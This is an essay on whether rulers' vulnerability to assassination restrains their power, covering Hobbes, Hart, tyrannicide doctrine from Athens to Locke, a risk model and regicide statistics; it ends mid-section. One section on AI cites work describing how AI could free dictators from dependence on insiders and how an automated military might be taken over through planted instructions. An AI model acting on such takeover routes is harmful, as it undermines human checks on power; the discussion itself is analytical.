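# Assassination and the Vulnerability of Rulers as a Check on Power

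## How a ruler's mortality can check power

Assassination is the deliberate killing of a particular public figure for political reasons, outside any court process. Kings, emperors, presidents and dictators have died this way, and writers since antiquity have disagreed about whether rulers govern less badly when they know that someone could kill them. The dispute starts from a physical fact whose best-known statement is in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote there that among human beings "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either through "secret machination" or by joining with others who face the same danger.

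Hobbes was describing people in general, living without a government, but his point applies most strongly to rulers, because almost none of their power comes from their own bodies. A king who commands a hundred thousand soldiers can still be killed by one person standing close enough. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes concluded that nobody, "how strong or wise soever he be", can count on living out a natural span while everyone keeps the right to do whatever they think survival requires. He took this as a reason to set up a sovereign and obey it, and he rejected tyrannicide, which its defenders describe as the killing of a tyrant.

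Three centuries later the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built part of a theory of law on the same fact. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart reasoned that no individual is powerful enough to dominate others alone for long, since "Even the strongest must sleep at times". This rough equality gives everyone, even the strong, a reason to accept rules of mutual restraint. Hart added that things might have been otherwise, since some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. If a few people were immensely stronger than the rest, or could do without sleep, they would gain little from compromise, and the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get.

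### Removal, restraint and dependence

A ruler's vulnerability could limit power in three ways, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Removal is the plainest way a ruler's mortality checks power. When a ruler dies, whatever the ruler was doing either stops or passes to a successor, so the value of the check depends heavily on who the successor is. Every ruler dies eventually, and an assassin only makes it happen sooner. Even a natural death can leave a regime vulnerable. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues noted that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at moments such as the death of a dictator. They worried that AI systems, being hard to "kill", could carry a regime's leadership through such moments. Removal can also change what sort of person leads, even if it frightens no one. In *The perennial alignment problem*, Freestone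 retells the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's account of early human groups, in which coalitions of weaker men killed domineering leaders over many generations until the species grew tamer.

Fear of assassination can restrain living rulers if their danger rises with misconduct and they know it. A ruler whose likely attackers act from delusion or private grievance gains no safety by being just. The ruler must also lack an easier way to become safe. Hobbes thought that people who fear one another have no protection so reasonable as "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or trickery until no remaining power could endanger them. By that reasoning, a frightened ruler might behave worse, jailing rivals and purging officers.

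A more unusual objection is that safety itself improves people. The forum post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is guardedly optimistic about one person or a few people controlling artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that humans tend to become better under good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances there are. This is conjecture, since nobody has yet lived in those conditions. The nearest available test is how past rulers with varying degrees of safety behaved.

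A ruler cannot govern alone and so must keep certain people content. This dependence can check the ruler's power without any attack and with hardly any fear. David Hume gave the classic statement of this in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. He observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so their governors have nothing but opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks (the sultan's slave soldiers) or his praetorian guard "like men", through what they believed and wanted. Guards who lose faith in a ruler can desert, ignore an order, stand aside while somebody else attacks or, at the extreme, kill the ruler themselves.

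A ruler's dependence on some people may do little good for everyone else. Hume's emperor had to satisfy the guard, and the guard might want nothing more than higher pay. Hart likewise argued that the coercive power of law needs the willing cooperation of some people, who may use it to hold down others whose support they don't need. The check protects more of the population when the state depends on more people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence over institutions, describes how states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and how the threat of an uprising or a coup has held back the worst abuses.

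### Who attacks

Attackers differ in how they reach the ruler and in what would dissuade them. Many come from outside the ruler's circle and act alone or with a handful of others, without a state or an army behind them. A huge number of people could become attackers of this kind, but they usually start far from the ruler and know little about the ruler's movements. In October 2026 Polish police arrested a man over an alleged plot to kill the prime minister, Donald Tusk. DW's *Poland arrests man over plot to kill PM Donald Tusk* (2026) reported that Tusk confirmed the arrest only hours after police received information about a possible plot.

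Insiders are people whose position gives them access to the ruler, such as guards, courtiers, relatives, ministers and officers. There are few of them, and each has already passed most of the barriers that stop an outsider. Hobbes observed that a man who locks his doors at night shows what he thinks of his fellow citizens, and that when he locks the chests inside his own house he shows what he thinks of his children and servants. Rulers can take many precautions against insiders, but they must still trust some of them. The people a ruler depends on are also almost all insiders.

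Foreign states can use intelligence services and air forces to kill a ruler. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in an Israeli and American attack on 28 February 2026, as Gambrell, Lidman and colleagues (2026) reported for the Associated Press. His son Mojtaba succeeded him eight days later. A foreign government chooses its targets mostly for its own strategic reasons, so fear of such an attack may restrain a ruler's conduct abroad but do little for the ruler's subjects. Foreign and insider threats can overlap, as when a foreign service recruits a guard. It makes sense to count that case only as an insider threat, because stopping it would require a defence against insiders.

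### Putting numbers on the risk

A ruler's danger is easier to reason about in pieces. For each kind of attacker, the risk in a given year is the product of four factors, and the ruler's total risk is the sum of those products:

yearly risk = the sum, over kinds of attacker, of (people able to try) × (share who try in a year) × (share not stopped beforehand) × (chance that an attack kills)

People are "able to try" if they could bring an attack within reach of the ruler. A plot counts as one try however many members it has, and for foreign states the unit is governments instead of people. The result is the expected number of fatal attacks in a year, which is close to the probability of at least one when the number is small.

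Each defence acts on particular factors. Bodyguards mainly lower the chance that an attack kills, but because would-be attackers know about them, they also lower the share who try. Threat assessment, judging from a person's behaviour whether they are moving towards an attack, raises the share who are stopped beforehand. Seclusion cuts the number of outsiders able to try, but protects much less against people secluded with the ruler. Automated guards would lower the chance that an attack kills, as human guards do, and by replacing them would also reduce the number of insiders. Laws against killing foreign leaders affect the share of governments that try.

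Suppose that a ruler faces a 2.4% chance of an attack each year and that one attack in four kills. Both figures are close to what economists have counted for national leaders since the late nineteenth century. The ruler then has a 0.6% chance of being assassinated each year. Over twenty years, the chance of being assassinated is about 11%, and the chance of facing at least one attack is about 38%. The risk of attack may restrain a ruler more than the risk of death, since a failed attack can also frighten a ruler.

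The 2.4% combines the first three factors for all attackers. Historians can count attacks, but they can seldom count the plots that police broke up and can never count the people who considered an attack but did not act, so they cannot tell from the record which factor keeps the rate low. The table below splits the total between outsiders and insiders, leaving out foreign states. Its inputs are invented, and chosen only so that they add up to the same 2.4% and 0.6%.

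| | People able to try | Share who try in a year | Share not stopped beforehand | Attacks per year | Chance that an attack kills | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 2.0% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Insiders | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 40% | 0.4% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Total | | | | 2.4% | 25% | 0.6% |

With these numbers, each insider is 2,500 times as dangerous as each outsider, although outsiders account for most of the deaths. A perfect defence against outsiders would reduce the twenty-year risk from 11% only to about 4%. The factors within a row are multiplied, so a single zero removes the risk from that kind of attacker. A ruler who could stop every outside plot in advance would therefore hardly need bodyguards against outsiders. But the total risk is the sum of the rows, so eliminating it would require a zero in every row.

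In practice the factors also affect one another. Better guards discourage attempts, and a ruler who withdraws from crowds relies more on a few intermediaries. A ruler's conduct mainly affects the share who try. If cruelty doubled that share in both rows, the yearly risk would rise from 0.6% to 1.2% and the twenty-year risk from 11% to about 21%, which might well make a ruler hesitate. But a ruler who could also halve the chance that an attack kills would bring the twenty-year risk back to 11% without being any less cruel. Protection can therefore weaken restraint even when the ruler is still far from invulnerable.

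### Which factors AI could change

The question about AI is which of these factors it could push close to zero, and against which attackers.

Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in bodily strength, and a secret plot is largely a contest of minds. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, a 2011 abstract, Bill Hibbard predicted that this equality would not last. If wealth buys intelligence, through enhanced brains or better machines, and intelligence brings wealth, the gap between people will keep growing. Much of Hobbes's argument would no longer apply to a ruler whose machines could out-think any conspirator. Machines also lack the weakness that Hart found in even the strongest man, the need to sleep.

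For attacks by outsiders, AI most obviously affects the share that is not stopped beforehand. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems support authoritarian practices, finds that they greatly reduce the money and labour needed to sustain large-scale surveillance. This means surveillance is no longer limited by the number of watchers a state can pay, though police may still fail to recognise the rare person who is about to attack.

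Surveillance also helps attackers, at least when the attacker is a state. According to *Iran's Ayatollah Ali Khamenei is killed in Israeli strike* (Northam, Hider and Kenyon, 2026), President Trump said when he announced Khamenei's death that the Iranian leader had been unable to avoid American intelligence and surveillance. Trump was boasting about a victory rather than measuring what surveillance contributed, and his statement doesn't show how much AI helped. Still, the same tools could lower a ruler's risk from small plots and raise the risk from a better-equipped government.

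The disagreement is sharpest over insiders, because AI might replace them outright. A dictator's people can abandon or overthrow the dictator, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would stop being true if AI that followed the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state. That would end the dictator's dependence on them, and most of the insider row would no longer apply. The paper also lists ways someone might take over an automated military, including political subversion and instructions that insiders plant in the systems. So the people who build, instruct and repair the machines would remain as insiders.

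*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. A state cannot jail or frighten software, so the "machine loyalty" a ruler would rely on is not loyalty in the human sense. Automation would also leave many citizens without work and with reason to resent the regime. In the terms used above, this could raise the share of outsiders who try.

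The two works differ mainly over whether AI would obey the ruler. The first draws its conclusion on the condition that it would, while the second predicts that autonomous AI will not stay under control. If the AI does not obey, a ruler who replaced his palace guard with it would have given up insiders he could at least pay, flatter and threaten for ones he could not influence in any of those ways.

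## Arguments for and against killing tyrants, from Athens to Locke

A doctrine of tyrannicide sets out which rulers deserve to die, to guide both potential killers and the people who will judge them afterwards. Its purpose is to put rulers in more danger the worse they behave. For two thousand years writers argued over how to define a tyrant, who may kill one and what the killer must try first. Their answers ranged from permitting anyone to kill a tyrant to permitting hardly anyone.

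### Athens

To the Greeks, a tyrant was a man who had taken sole power by force, even if he ruled mildly. A family of tyrants ruled Athens from about 545 to 510 BC. In 514, two citizens, Harmodius and his older lover Aristogeiton, killed Hipparchus, the brother of the ruling tyrant Hippias. Athenians came to revere the pair as the men who had freed the city.

The historian Thucydides thought his fellow citizens were badly wrong about this. *Examples of Love*, a set of translated texts from the University of North Carolina Wilmington, includes his account from *History of the Peloponnesian War*. Harmodius had rejected Hipparchus's advances, and Hipparchus took revenge by publicly humiliating Harmodius's sister. The lovers then planned to overthrow the tyranny at the Panathenaea, the city's great festival. They recruited only a few accomplices and hoped the crowd would join in once the attack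 began. On the day, they saw one of their accomplices chatting with Hippias, concluded that he had betrayed them, and rushed to kill Hipparchus instead. Hippias survived, grew more fearful, and put many citizens to death before a Spartan army removed him.

Cartledge (2026), in *Assassinations, Elections and Democracy*, accepts this version and asks why the democracy made heroes of the pair anyway. The city did not want to credit Sparta, which soon invaded again to end the new regime, and had no better candidate for a founder. Shear (2012), in *Religion and the Polis*, argues that bronze statues of them stood in the main square by about 507 and that the city made yearly offerings to them at the Panathenaea. In Xenophon's dialogue *Hiero*, a tyrant complains that cities put statues of men who kill tyrants in their temples.

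Athenian lawmakers later promised similar honours to anyone who followed the example. The manuscripts of a speech by the orator Andocides contain what purports to be a decree that a man named Demophantos proposed in 410, after the fall of a short-lived oligarchy. In the translation on Perseus, anyone who overthrows the democracy, or holds public office afterwards, becomes a public enemy whom others may kill with impunity. All Athenians had to swear to kill such a person "by word and by deed, by my vote and by my hand". The killer would receive half the dead man's property. If the would-be killer died in the attempt, the city would treat his children as it had treated those of Harmodius and Aristogeiton.

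A similar law survives on stone. Eukrates proposed it in 337/6 BC, soon after Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens. Under the text in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law against tyranny, 337/6 BC*, whoever kills a person who sets up a tyranny or overthrows the democracy "shall be without guilt". Members of the Areopagus, an old and prestigious council, would lose their citizenship and property if they went on meeting after a coup. Both laws identify the tyrant by a public event, the fall of the democracy, rather than by his character. Any citizen may kill him without a trial or a warning because the people have condemned him in advance.

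A successful tyrant could repeal such laws, so it isn't obvious what they achieved. The historian David Teegarden, in *Death to Tyrants!* (2014), argues that they solved a coordination problem. After a coup, most citizens may want to resist, but each fears being the only one to do so. In a group of a hundred democrats, one might be willing to act alone, another after seeing one person act, another after seeing two, and so on up to ninety-nine. If the first person acts, all the others eventually join, but without that person nobody acts, even though the other ninety-nine still want the regime gone.

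The laws would affect this chain in two places. Offering the killer impunity, money and a statue makes it more likely that somebody will act first. A public oath shows each citizen how many others have promised to follow, and everyone knows that the others have seen this too. Would-be tyrants also know it, and may never try to seize power. Teegarden's model case is the murder in 411 of Phrynichus, a leader of the oligarchy. The oligarchy's opponents had not known how large the conspiracy was or who belonged to it. As Gottesman's review of *Death to Tyrants!* (2014) summarizes the case, the killing showed that people were ready to act, and an uprising followed. Oligarchs seem to have understood this logic too. At Erythrai, in Asia Minor, they removed the sword from a statue of a local tyrant-killer, and the democrats repaired the statue when they regained power.

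The evidence that the Athenian oath worked is thin. Teegarden credits it with rallying citizens against the Thirty, the much bloodier oligarchy of 404–403. Harris (2015), in *The Authenticity of the Document at Andocides On the Mysteries 95-98*, argues that the text in Andocides is a forgery, full of wording found in no genuine decree, and that Athens passed the real decree in 403 or soon after. If so, the oath came too late to help bring down the Thirty. Harris adds that Xenophon reports two speeches by the Thirty's opponents during the fighting, and neither speaker mentions an oath. Alan Sommerstein has defended the document, as Hansen (2015) notes, but its authenticity would not explain why neither speaker mentions the oath. Harris's own narrative gives some support to the broader idea that an assassination can embolden a regime's opponents. After Phrynichus was murdered in 411, moderate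 critics of the oligarchy then in power grew bolder, and soldiers stopped building its fort at the harbour. The democracy next fell in 322 to a Macedonian army, against which a law encouraging lone killers was of little use.

A more basic difficulty, according to Gottesman, is that a crowd will follow an assassin only if it already sees the victim as a tyrant, and no law can guarantee that it will. When Timoleon of Corinth killed his brother, supposedly to prevent a tyranny, the city divided over it. Years later a fellow citizen told him that people would think he had killed a tyrant if he now served them well, and a brother if he served them badly. Similarly, according to Cartledge, one of the men credited with killing Phrynichus went to jail under one government and received a golden crown from the next.

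The laws may also have made politics more dangerous. Gray (2017), in a review of *Death to Tyrants!*, suggests that they encouraged each side to call the other tyrants or traitors, and cites Argos in 370 BC as a warning of where this could lead. Popular leaders there stirred up suspicion of prominent citizens, some of whom responded by plotting a coup. A crowd then clubbed about 1,200 suspects to death, and killed the original accusers too when they tried to calm things down.

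### Cicero, John of Salisbury and Aquinas

Cicero wrote *De Officiis* ("On Duties") in the months after senators murdered Julius Caesar in March 44 BC. Caesar had won power in a civil war and accepted the title of dictator for life. Sententiae Antiquae's *Accepting Useful Tyranny* (2021) translates a passage in which Cicero calls seizing control of a free state "patricide of the fatherland". Cicero uses Caesar's killing to show how circumstances change duties. He writes that killing a friend is normally among the worst crimes, but that the Roman people consider it the finest of deeds if the friend is a tyrant.

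Cicero argues that people owe one another duties as parts of a single body. A tyrant has cut himself off from that body, so the others may remove him as a surgeon removes a dead limb. Cicero sets no procedure for strangers, but he says a son whose father is trying to seize power should plead, then accuse, then threaten, and put the country's safety before his father's only if the country faces ruin. The argument is weakest in its appeal to what the Roman people thought, since after Caesar's funeral a crowd went looking for Caesar's killers to burn down their houses.

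The English churchman John of Salisbury writes in Book Four of *Policraticus* (1159) that the chief difference between a prince and a tyrant is that the prince obeys the law. This test judges a ruler by how he uses power rather than how he gained it, so a king who came to the throne lawfully can still be a tyrant. Elsewhere in the work John writes that killing a tyrant is lawful and just, and he cites biblical killers such as Ehud and Judith. But he also holds that nobody may kill a ruler to whom he has sworn an oath or owes fealty, that nobody may use poison, and that the safest remedy is prayer. The rule about oaths and fealty would bar most of the men who could get near a feudal king, since they had sworn fealty to him.

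Scholars disagree about whether John was prescribing anything. The historian Jan van Laarhoven (2016), in *Thou shalt not slay a tyrant!*, refers to a "so-called theory" and questions the common claim that John was the first medieval defender of tyrannicide. John's account of William Rufus, the English king killed by an arrow in 1100, is consistent with that doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epicurean Tyrant* (2022), John's main lesson about tyrants is that God ordains a bad end for all of them, by one means or another. In Rufus's case the means may have been the king's own misdirected shot. If God reliably punishes tyrants, subjects need no licence to punish them. Other scholars find a positive duty to kill tyrants in John's picture of the commonwealth as a body whose members must all protect the whole, but John's own restrictions make it hard to see who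 could have carried out that duty.

Thomas Aquinas discussed the question twice, and his answers seem to conflict. In the 1250s, he addressed Cicero's praise of Caesar's killers in his commentary on the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of the time. He explained that Cicero meant a case where a man takes power by violence against his subjects' will and they cannot appeal to any superior to judge him. He wrote that someone who kills such a man to free his country earns praise and a reward. Readers still disagree about whether Aquinas was endorsing this view or only explaining it.

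In *De regno* ("On Kingship"), from about 1267, Aquinas wrote that subjects should put up with a moderate tyranny, since a failed revolt enrages the tyrant and a successful one often brings in somebody worse. He retold the story of an old woman of Syracuse who prayed daily for the tyrant Dionysius to stay alive, because each of the city's rulers had been harsher than the last. If the tyranny becomes unbearable, he argued, private persons still may not act on their own judgement, but a people with the right to choose its king may depose him. If a superior has the right to appoint the king, the people should appeal to that superior, and if neither remedy exists, to God.

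Aquinas supported this last rule by arguing that wicked men take the risk of killing a ruler more often than good men do, and that they find a just king's rule as irksome as a tyrant's. Letting private persons kill tyrants would therefore endanger good kings as well as bad ones. If he was right, such killings could hardly restrain rulers, since a king would gain little safety by ruling justly.

The two works conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier passage concerns an invader with no right to rule, while the later one mainly concerns a king who abuses a power he rightly holds. In *De regno* Aquinas even excuses Ehud, who stabbed a Moabite king ruling over Israel, reasoning that Ehud had killed an enemy rather than his people's ruler.

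### Usurpers and lawful rulers

The Italian jurist Bartolus of Sassoferrato put this difference into lasting legal form in *De tyranno*, written in the 1350s. He distinguished a tyrant "by defect of title", who has no right to the power he holds, from a tyrant "by conduct", who has a valid title but rules for his own benefit, for instance by keeping his subjects poor and divided. Bartolus was mainly concerned with whether a tyrant's judgments and contracts were binding, and he expected a superior such as the emperor to depose a lawful lord who misruled. Later writers turned his categories into a rule that anyone may kill a usurper, as anyone may fight off an invader, but only a public authority may act against a lawful ruler.

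Titles are a matter of record, so this rule is easier to apply than a test of cruelty. But it is an odd check on misrule, because it allows a mild usurper to be killed while leaving a murderous hereditary king answerable only to institutions that he may already control. Most of these writers also agreed that a usurper becomes lawful once his subjects freely accept him, so he can escape the rule by holding power long enough to win their consent. Titles could also be disputed. In 1400 Coluccio Salutati, the chancellor of Florence, applied the same categories to Caesar and concluded that he had been a lawful ruler and Brutus a murderer.

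Jean Petit, a Paris theologian, stretched the doctrine furthest. In November 1407 John, Duke of Burgundy, ordered the murder of his cousin and rival Louis, Duke of Orléans, the brother of King Charles VI of France. Hired men killed Louis in a Paris street. The following March Petit defended Burgundy at court with a syllogism: it is lawful and meritorious to kill a tyrant, Louis was a tyrant, and therefore Burgundy had done well. Since Louis had never been king, Petit widened the word "tyrant" to cover a subject who schemes to take the crown. He held that any subject could kill such a man without orders, and by ambush or deceit.

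Another Paris theologian, Jean Gerson, campaigned against the speech for years. In July 1415 the Council of Constance, a general assembly of the Catholic Church, condemned as heretical the proposition that any subject may and should kill any tyrant, by trickery if need be, despite any oath and without waiting for a judge's sentence. This was close to Petit's position, but the council named neither him nor Burgundy. The condemnation also did not cover narrower positions, such as allowing the killing only of usurpers or only after a sentence. Four years later, companions of the heir to the French throne killed Burgundy at a meeting called to make peace.

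### From magistrates to lone killers

The Reformation left many Christians under rulers whom they regarded as enemies of God. *Vindiciae contra tyrannos* ("A Defence against Tyrants", 1579) came from the French Protestants, who had lost thousands in the massacres of 1572. Its pseudonymous author was probably Philippe Duplessis-Mornay or Hubert Languet. Its argument rests on two covenants. In the first, the king and the people promise God to keep the true religion. In the second, the king promises the people to rule justly, and they promise to obey him if he does.

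A usurper has made no covenant with the people, so even private persons may resist him with force. A lawful king who breaks his covenant is answerable to the people as a whole, represented by the estates, the great officers of the kingdom and lesser magistrates. They should warn him first and take up arms only when other means have failed. Private persons must wait for a magistrate to lead them, and meanwhile may only flee or suffer. The author allows that God might call an individual directly, as he called Ehud, but urges anyone who feels such a call to examine it with great suspicion.

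The Scottish humanist George Buchanan gave individuals a broader right to kill tyrants. In *De jure regni apud Scotos* (1579) he defended the Scots who had forced Mary, Queen of Scots, off the throne in 1567. He argued that kings hold power under a mutual pact with their people, who may call them to account in court like anyone else. A king who breaks the pact and tears society apart becomes a tyrant and a public enemy, with whom the people are justly at war, and in a just war each individual has the right to kill the enemy. (The lawyers Gentili and Grotius took up the separate question of whether one state may kill another's ruler.) Buchanan also tutored Mary's son, the future James I of England, who came to detest the book.

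The most notorious Catholic text was *De rege* (1599), which the Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana wrote to instruct King Philip III. Mariana opens his chapter on tyrants with the friar Jacques Clément, who had killed Henry III of France ten years earlier. Mariana agrees that anyone may kill a usurper, but he says subjects should bear a lawful king's vices for as long as they can. If the king is ruining the state, a public assembly should warn him, and if he refuses to reform, the assembly may depose him, declare him an enemy and kill him.

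Mariana then argued that if the tyrant prevents any assembly from meeting, a private person who carries out the people's evident wish does no wrong. To keep this from becoming a matter of private opinion, he required that the public already regard the king as a tyrant and said the killer should consult learned and serious men. But a people that cannot assemble has no reliable way to make its wish evident, so the would-be killer has to guess at it.

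In May 1610 François Ravaillac, a Catholic layman troubled by visions, stabbed Henry IV of France to death because he believed the king was about to make war on the pope. Under interrogation he denied knowing Mariana's *De rege*, and he had consulted nobody who approved of his plan. The Paris theologians nonetheless renewed the old condemnation of Petit's thesis, the Parlement of Paris had *De rege* burned, and the head of the Jesuits forbade members of the order to teach that anyone might kill a king on a plea of tyranny. Mariana's conditions would have ruled out Ravaillac's act, but his critics could reply that they would not restrain a man like Ravaillac, who would not read them.

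John Milton wrote *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* (1649) around the time of Charles I's trial and execution. He defined a tyrant as a ruler who disregards law and the common good and reigns only for himself and his faction. It did not matter whether he came to the crown "by wrong or by right", so Bartolus's distinction between the two is irrelevant under this definition. Milton argued that all people are born free and that kings hold power in trust, so a people may remove its king even if he is no tyrant. It may put him to death only if he is a tyrant or wicked, and only after what Milton's title page calls "due conviction". If the ordinary magistrates refuse to act, the right passes to "any, who have the power", which in January 1649 meant the army.

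*Killing No Murder* (1657) applied the doctrine to Oliver Cromwell, who had risen to power through that revolution. The pamphlet, largely the work of the former army officer Edward Sexby, opens with a mock dedication crediting Cromwell with the honour of dying for his people. Sexby asked whether Cromwell was a tyrant, whether it was lawful to kill him, and whether killing him would do any good. He argued that Cromwell was a tyrant both because he had no title to rule and because he ruled by force. He also compared Cromwell with marks of tyranny taken from ancient authors and from Machiavelli, who had analysed conspiracies mainly as a practical problem.

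Sexby defends the lone killer on the ground that no court can try a tyrant. People give up private revenge because magistrates will punish wrongdoers for them. A tyrant has placed himself above every magistrate, so the right to punish him returns to each person he has wronged, and nobody can fairly demand a trial that he has made impossible. This argument answers the usual objection about procedure more directly than Mariana did. It also leaves no step between deciding that a ruler is a tyrant and killing him. Sexby died a prisoner in the Tower of London in January 1658, and Cromwell died of illness that September.

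### Hobbes's objection

Hobbes had already answered such arguments. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* he listed the reading of Greek and Roman authors among the causes of rebellion. Those authors, he wrote, make it lawful and even praiseworthy for anyone to kill a king, "provided before he do it he call him tyrant". They defend tyrannicide rather than regicide, but leave the killer to decide which of the two he is committing. In chapter 19 Hobbes had explained that he thought the word "tyranny" useless because people who dislike a monarchy call it a tyranny.

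Hobbes set out the argument more fully in *De Cive* ("On the Citizen", 1642). In his view, a ruler who holds power without right is an enemy, and killing him is an act of war that needs no special doctrine to justify it. But subjects have no standing to judge a ruler who holds power by right, because they have handed over that judgement to the sovereign. Hobbes thus accepted the part of the traditional rule that allowed killing usurpers, but rejected all of Buchanan's and Mariana's arguments that a lawful king's misconduct could justify killing him.

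Hobbes's dilemma depends on its second half, which assumes that a right to rule has no conditions. The writers he was attacking thought that it did. A king who held power under a pact could lose his right by breaking it, and then he too would be an enemy. But Hobbes's practical point still holds against this reply. Somebody must decide whether the king has broken the pact, and if each subject may decide, the king's life depends on the least reasonable of them. The long quarrel over Timoleon, Caesar and Louis of Orléans suggests that whether a man counted as a tyrant did depend on who was judging. Hobbes's own solution has a similar problem, since it leaves nobody entitled to say that a sovereign has gone too far.

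### Whether Locke permits assassination

John Locke accepted that a ruler's right has conditions and tried to find a better judge of whether he has broken them. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he defined tyranny as "the exercise of power beyond right", and distinguished it from usurpation, which is exercising a power that belongs to someone else. Locke argued that a ruler who uses force against his people without authority enters a state of war with them. Their trust in him then ends, and power returns to the community, which may set up a new government. Locke wrote that "the people shall be judge" of whether the ruler has broken the trust.

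Locke mostly asked when a society may replace its government, whereas earlier writers had asked what a subject may do to a tyrant. The ruler might die in the process of replacing a government, but killing a ruler does not by itself give the killer a right to choose the next one.

Locke laid down no separate rule about assassination, but under his general principles a lone assassin could justly kill a ruler who really had made war on his subjects. Locke held that a person under attack who has no judge to appeal to may kill the attacker "for the same reason that he may kill a wolf or a lion". A ruler at war with his people has lost the authority that once protected him and is an attacker like any other. Nothing in this reasoning limits the killing to a battlefield or requires an army to do it. Locke also gave individuals the right to resist. Where "the body of the people, or any single man"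 suffers oppression and can find no judge on earth, they may "appeal to heaven", by which he meant using force.

Locke nonetheless placed considerable restrictions on killing a ruler. He argued that a victim may kill a robber who draws a sword, but not a cheat who refuses to return a hundred pounds, because in the second case there is time to go to court. By the same reasoning, nobody may kill a ruler while courts or a parliament can still give redress. Locke also accepted that the law may make a king's person sacred while his government lasts, even if he commits some private wrongs. He thought it safer for a few subjects to suffer occasionally than for the head of state to be "easily, and upon slight occasions, exposed". In his view, anyone who appeals to heaven must be sure of his cause and will answer to God if he is wrong.

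Locke expected critics to say that all this would lead to constant disorder. He replied that people put up with a great deal before they resist, and that one man or a few oppressed men can no more disturb a government without wide support than "a raving mad-man" can. This is plausible for rebellion, which needs numbers, but much less so for assassination, because one person can kill a king whom most of his subjects want to keep, as Ravaillac did. Locke knew about assassination plots. He had fled to Holland in 1683, after the discovery of one against Charles II and his brother, and historians disagree about how close he was to the plotters. Because rebels need followers, the people's judgement counts in practice, whereas an assassin can act solely on his own judgement that the ruler is at war with the people, which is the danger Hobbes had pointed to.

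## How often rulers have been killed

Murder was a fairly common way for a reign to end. *Killing Kings* (2011), by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, covers 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between AD 600 and 1800. According to the University of Cambridge, 22% of the royal deaths were bloody, including accidents and deaths in battle, and 15% were murders. Eisner put the murder rate at about 1,000 per 100,000 ruler-years, which means a monarch had about a 1% risk of being murdered in each year in office. *Territorial State Capacity and Elite Violence* (Baten, Keywood and Wamser, 2021) gives a homicide rate of 65 to 70 per 100,000 people for fourteenth-century Italy. The average European monarch was therefore about fifteen times as likely to be murdered in a given year as an ordinary Italian in that very violent century.

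### Rome and China

Roman emperors fared much worse. In 2019 the aerospace engineer Joseph Saleh measured how long each emperor lasted, as engineers measure how long machine parts last before failing. Georgia Tech (2020), where Saleh teaches, reported that 43 of the 69 rulers of the unified empire (62%), from Augustus to Theodosius, died violently, including by suicide and in battle. Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Saleh's data in *Power laws in the Roman Empire* and put the share assassinated at almost 40%.

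An emperor's risk of violent death was highest just after he took power. It then fell for about eleven years in Saleh's model, and for about thirteen in the one that Ramos and colleagues prefer, before rising again. Both models imply that, if nothing else ended the reign first, about one emperor in six would die violently within a year, half within ten years and three-quarters within twenty.

The late rise in risk rests on few cases, since Saleh's model assigns it to about an eighth of the emperors, or eight or nine men. The early fall is better supported. Emperors may have become safer as they placed their own men in key posts, or the weakest may have died first, leaving those who had been safer all along. Either way, an average yearly risk understates the danger to a new emperor and overstates it for one who had survived his first few years.

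*A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covers 1,948 rulers of 448 states between 1046 BCE and 1911 CE. Of these, 35.7% died unnaturally, a rate of about 2,900 per 100,000 ruler-years. This is nearly three times Eisner's figure for Europe, though Chen and Lin report a still higher rate for Islamic sultans.

Much of the gap between China and Europe probably comes from which rulers are counted. Chen and Lin's total includes hundreds of petty kings who ruled fragments of China while it was divided, but they also analyse 341 mainstream emperors separately. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an online comparison of several datasets, reproduces their chart for these emperors. After about 700, the emperors' rate stays close to the European one, and both fall almost to zero by 1800.

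### National leaders since 1875

The best-known modern series comes from the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who counted attacks on the most powerful person in each country from 1875 to 2004. They left out coups in which a group killed the leader to seize power. They found 298 attempts. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. According to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a leader's risk of assassination peaked at nearly 1% a year in the 1910s and had fallen below 0.3% by the time they wrote. Assassinations nevertheless became more frequent worldwide, mainly because there were many more countries and therefore more leaders. A national leader was assassinated in nearly two of every three years since 1950.

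Later cases suggest that the risk has stayed low. Soldiers killed President João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau in 2009. According to News Central TV's *Seven World Leaders Killed Through Military Action*, Muammar Gaddafi died near Sirte in October 2011, late in Libya's civil war, after NATO aircraft attacked his convoy. Statista, using an Associated Press list, shows no president or prime minister killed in the next ten years. Then in 2021 President Idriss Déby of Chad died fighting rebels, and hired gunmen murdered President Jovenel Moïse of Haiti. Ali Khamenei's death in February 2026 brings the total to five. Others were nearly killed, including the Slovak prime minister Robert Fico, whom a gunman gravely injured in 2024.

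Five deaths between 2005 and 2026, among roughly 190 national leaders at any one time, give a rate of about 0.12% a year. The list may be incomplete, but even if it misses as many deaths as it includes, the rate would be below 0.3%. Three of the five died in wars. Counting only the other two, Vieira and Moïse, as victims of assassination gives a rate of about 0.05%.

### The risk over a whole reign

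If a ruler faces the same risk *p* every year, the chance of dying by assassination within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses this formula for a twenty-year reign, except for Rome, where the risk changed too much from year to year, so the figure comes from the fitted models.

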